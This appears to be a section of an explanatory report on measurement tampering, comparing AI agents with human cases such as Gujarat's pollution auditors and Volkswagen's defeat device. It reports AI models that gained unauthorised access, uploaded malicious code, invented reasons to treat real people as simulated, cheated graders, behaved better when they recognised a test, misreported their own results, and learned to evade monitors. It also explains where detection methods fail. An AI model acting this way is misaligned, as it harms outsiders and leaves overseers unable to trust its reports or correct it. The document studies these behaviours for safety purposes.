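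Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three related incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and Anthropic later reported a fourth. In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. PyPI lets anyone publish a new package, so no maintainer had to approve it. However, a new package is less dangerous than a corrupted update to an established one, because it reaches only people who choose to install it.

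All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which supplied the environment that should have isolated the agents. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the agents to the real internet. This was a common-cause failure, like a flaw in a shared vision module, because one supplier's mistake affected several tests.

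### Replaying the attack

AISI then investigated whether the attack was a freak event. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models into 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason models gave in their written reasoning for not doing so.

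| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
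| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a zero in the table, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly treated the attack as wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it didn't think it could carry the attack out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might go ahead. This is another reason for the factory to put the measurement chain out of reach, because practical obstacles kept some models from attacking when their own judgement might not have.

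Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but the cause is uncertain. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The newer Claude models raised it far more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't separate the effect of training from that of test awareness. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret. It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

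In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from the point in the original incident just before it submitted the malicious change. They edited its summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such edits, it attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person.

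Asking an agent whether it would tamper is therefore a poor way to find out. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning, and every instance they found favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue.

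### Rates in current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from the company's previous rating of very low. The card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

Rates of ordinary cheating vary widely between current models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with a grader. In one example, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

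Different tests can also give very different results for the same model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation, but peralice found that Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs in a test environment designed to tempt it. A model that rarely attacks outsiders may therefore still tamper with its own grader.

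In the same experiment, peralice measured the effect of telling a model about the test by adding one sentence to the prompt that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, if a model cheats five times as often when nobody mentions a test, its score on an obvious test will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. Across the full benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In some of its runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its own code, so a reader who trusted its account would have missed the cheating.

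*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports how often a model treated a situation as a test and let that affect what it did. The rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

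### How many cases nobody finds

Case reports cover only the cases that somebody noticed. METR gives a rare indication of how many it may have missed, because it compared its two detection methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three cases of cheating and the AI monitor found four, with two cases in common.

Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations. If the two methods find cases independently, the estimated total is

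3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

The two methods found five different cases between them, so by this estimate they missed one. The estimate rests on very few cases, and it is probably too low because it assumes the methods are independent. Both are best at finding blatant cheating, so they overlap more than independent methods would. Neither is likely to catch an agent that raises its score modestly with code that looks like honest work.

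Reading a model's private reasoning can help detect cheating. METR built a classifier to look for plans to cheat, and OpenAI ran it on the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR reviewed the 15 cases rated most suspicious and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. But o3 described its cheating plainly, whereas Mythos 5 often argued that its targets weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues note that this sort of reasoning would probably have kept Anthropic's monitor from catching one of the company's own incidents.

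Even a very large search can miss tampering that it was not designed to find. After its incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. An initial scan had selected those transcripts because they showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That method suits a search for attacks on outsiders, but an agent could alter a timer on its own machine without leaving any such sign.

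Outsiders also can't usually tell whether training rewarded the behaviour. CUDA-L1's developers could, because they had the training records. o3 received no reward for its score in METR's tests, but METR takes the cheating as evidence that similar tricks had earned rewards in training. This is plausible because the tests resemble the tasks that developers train on, but only OpenAI could confirm it. *Reward Hacking* reports that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts to check this for Mythos Preview.

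When developers find such cases in training, METR suggests repairing the scoring function rather than penalising the agent whenever a monitor catches it. METR warns that the penalty also teaches the agent to evade the monitor, as the agent in Uesato and colleagues' block world learned to do.

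## Evidence from human auditors, monitors and meters

The separation-of-duties argument grew out of long experience with people who falsified measurements and others who were hired to check them. Economists have tested parts of the argument that nobody has yet tested on AI agents. In particular, they have changed what a measurer stands to gain while keeping the same measurer.

### Who pays the auditor

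Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran on this system with the state's pollution regulator.

The system already had safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, the regulator recertified teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300, less than the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

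The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and picked about half at random for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors got a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings.
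- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the ordinary plants. The ordinary auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney), but the colleges found that 59% did.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
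|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

*"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.*

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because the effect was at least as large when Duflo and colleagues compared firms with themselves. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system. Every auditor in the trial was a third party, so being a third party can't have been enough to make them honest.

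The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants got them as a package. But reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered. An auditor in the most accurate half earned about $350 more per audit than one in the least accurate quarter, which was more than the price of a cheap report. This is roughly Tirole's remedy for bribery, which is to make reporting the truth pay at least as well as staying silent.

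The re-checks probably mattered too. A team that audited the maximum of 15 plants in a year and invented one set of readings at each would have had about a 96% chance of being re-checked at least once. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

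Honest reports also led factories to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the worst polluters, probably because plants just over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. According to the regulator's records, it threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity or water, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

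The reform also left plants able to avoid filing an audit. Around 30% filed none, although the rules allowed the regulator to shut them down for it, and Duflo and colleagues see signs that these included especially dirty plants in the comparison group. An honest auditor doesn't help if the plant can go without the report, just as an accurate vision module doesn't help if the agent can disconnect it and still receive its reward.

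Each audit firm served many plants, so it was a kind of shared component. Under the old system, sharing made the problem worse because the firm's other customers also wanted lenient reports, and a reputation for leniency would bring in more business. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence from a companion paper that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but that clearly wasn't enough to keep reports accurate. As with Vaid's agents, the effect of sharing depended on what the other users wanted.

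### Machines in place of officials

Gujarat kept its human auditors and changed their incentives. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, by Greenstone, He and colleagues, reports that China instead automated its air monitoring to counter suspected tampering by local authorities.

Cities switched to automatic monitors on different days, so researchers could estimate how much the old figures had understated pollution. The amount of dust in the air changes with the weather and the season, but there is no reason for it to jump on the day a city automates its monitoring. Greenstone and colleagues (2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch in 654 separate analyses, and found that reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

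According to an American Economic Association note on the study, the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities and statistically significant in 33 of them, which points to widespread manipulation rather than a few bad cities. An earlier version of the paper by Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. New instruments might also read higher than old ones for reasons other than manipulation, and if that difference were proportional, it would look largest where the air was dirtiest. It's harder to see why the difference would depend on income, although poorer cities could differ in other ways.

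Residents had good reason to want accurate figures, since they used them to decide how to protect themselves. After automation, they searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that many had previously relied on figures that were too low and bought too little protection. Errors in this shared measurement harmed them, but most had no instrument of their own to compare it with.

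Automation kept people from writing down false numbers, but they could still tamper with the air that reached the instruments. In 2016, officials in the city of Xi'an got into monitoring stations and blocked the air intakes with cotton gauze, which filtered out some of the dust. Courts later convicted several of them. In 2018, a court convicted 16 people in Linfen, including the former head of the city's environmental bureau, of interfering with six monitoring stations about a hundred times within a year. The monitors correctly measured the air that reached them, just as the camera in the factory would correctly record a photograph placed over its lens.

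### A test that the product could recognise

Volkswagen passed its emissions tests without tampering with the instruments or bribing anyone. American regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

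Under the definitions used for agents, this is reward gaming. The whole measurement chain worked, and an independent regulator had designed the test. Every car maker used the same procedure, but that didn't help, because a shared test has to be standardised and public, which makes it easy to recognise.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The researchers hadn't set out to catch Volkswagen. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Regulators pursued the discrepancy for more than a year. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the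 next year without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The road measurement worked because the software could not detect that it was being tested, even though road tests are less precise than laboratory tests. Gujarat had a milder version of the same problem. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, whereas the re-checks were unannounced.

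Of the human cases, Volkswagen's has the closest parallel in recent AI models, since Claude Fable 5.2 also behaved better when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but an agent could learn it in training if its developers penalise cheating only in situations that look like tests.

### A thermometer with bets on it

The best evidence that other users can protect a shared measurement comes from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris, run by Météo-France, the national weather service. Pilots and air traffic controllers use its readings for take-offs and landings, and insurers use them to settle policies that pay out in certain weather. In 2026, Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, was also using them to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

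On the evening of 6 April, the temperature reading suddenly rose by about 4°C. On 15 April it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell abruptly, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike set that day's high. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an anonymous trader who had staked $119 on the second day made a profit of $21,398, and that no other station in the area recorded the jump.

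Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, it cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" as well as the data. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from France's gambling regulator, ANJ. The hairdryer is only a theory from online forums. Nobody has publicly established what heated the sensor or whether any of the winning traders were involved.

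Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged both spikes, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. So did Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather company HD Rain. He told Insurance Journal that he spotted the problem quickly because his firm watches that station closely to certify insurance policies. He had no connection with the betting and needed accurate readings for his own work, so he is the sort of user that the argument for shared components relies on.

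Several things made this detection possible, and few of them are present in the paperclip factory. Everybody read the same sensor, so the interference gave every user the false reading. The data was public and frequent enough to show a 12-minute jump. Neighbouring stations provided a comparison, and some of the people watching were experts who knew what weather to expect on an April evening in Paris. If someone had instead altered the figure on its way to Polymarket, HD Rain's data would have stayed correct and Hallali would have had nothing to report.

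Noticing the first spike also didn't stop the payouts. Enthusiasts flagged it that evening, but Polymarket was still using the same sensor nine days later. It switched to one at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April. Mealha (2026) reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that Polymarket neither cancelled the bets nor refunded the losers. For an agent in training, the equivalent would be a false reward that strengthens the behaviour before anybody complains.

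Sharing the thermometer may even have caused the problem. When it only helped aircraft land, hardly anyone had a reason to warm it up. Once the bets depended on it, people could profit from a false reading, and the pilots bore some of the risk. This is an unusual case of what Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in mechanisms that many users share, because the new user brought the motive for an attack and the older users had no say in it.

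Polymarket replaced one sensor with another, so a single false reading could still settle a bet. Using the median reading from three stations would have made the April spikes harmless, because the other two stations recorded normal temperatures and heating one sensor does not affect sensors elsewhere in Paris.

That remedy depends on the measured quantity being hard to manipulate. Financial platforms that run on automatic contracts also rely on outside data, which they get from price feeds called oracles. In October 2022, a trader took about $110 million from one such platform, Mango Markets, by buying its thinly traded token until the price had risen more than tenfold and then borrowing against the inflated value of his position. The feed correctly reported prices from several exchanges, but using several gave little protection because the trader had moved the actual price on them. A developer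 who cross-checks an agent should consider, for each measurement, whether the agent could change the measured quantity more easily than it could do the task.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Gujarat's plants resemble AI developers more than AI agents. Each plant picked the firm that audited it, and a company that tests its own model picks the benchmark, the settings and often the outside evaluator. The human evidence applies almost directly to developers because the people involved have the same motives. It applies much less to a camera or a fixed piece of software, which has no motive to get a contract renewed.

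Penalties that deter people work less well on AI agents. The Paris bet returned about 180 times its stake, so if the stake were all a bettor could lose, anyone able to heat the sensor would come out ahead by succeeding once in 180 tries. The prospect of arrest deters most people. An agent can't go to prison, and the prospect of being retrained or withdrawn deters it only if it takes that into account when it acts. Deducting points during training does affect what an agent learns, but it may learn only to avoid the detector.

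Reputation also works differently for AI judges. A Gujarat audit firm that lost its certificate would lose all its future audits. An AI judge has no future business of its own to lose, although the company that sells it does. One advantage of an AI judge is that a developer can start a fresh copy for every case, with no memory of past clients, so it can't build up the reputation for leniency that benefited auditors in Gujarat.

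Speed could help either the agent or its checkers. In the reformed system, the typical re-check came ten days after the audit, which was soon enough because a factory's pollution changes slowly and its auditor was paid later. In ten days, a training run could reward a trick many thousands of times. But developers can also check faster and more cheaply than any inspector. Gujarat could afford to re-check only one in five results, but re-running a program on a clean machine may take seconds, so developers can often re-check every result and withhold the reward until the check is done.

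The number of attempts may be the biggest difference between people and AI agents. Suppose someone who interferes with a sensor has a 2% chance of getting caught each time. After 100 attempts, the chance of being caught at least once is 87%, so few people would try that often. An agent in training may make 100,000 attempts at a task, and if nobody looks at the failures, it isn't penalized for them. A trick that works once in 10,000 tries would then succeed about ten times, and each success would make the next one more likely.

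Those failures are also the developer's best opportunity to detect tampering. An agent's failed attempts are usually in its logs, whereas an official who tries the locked door of a monitoring station may leave no trace. If a monitor flagged just one failed attempt in a thousand, 10,000 failures would produce about ten warnings.
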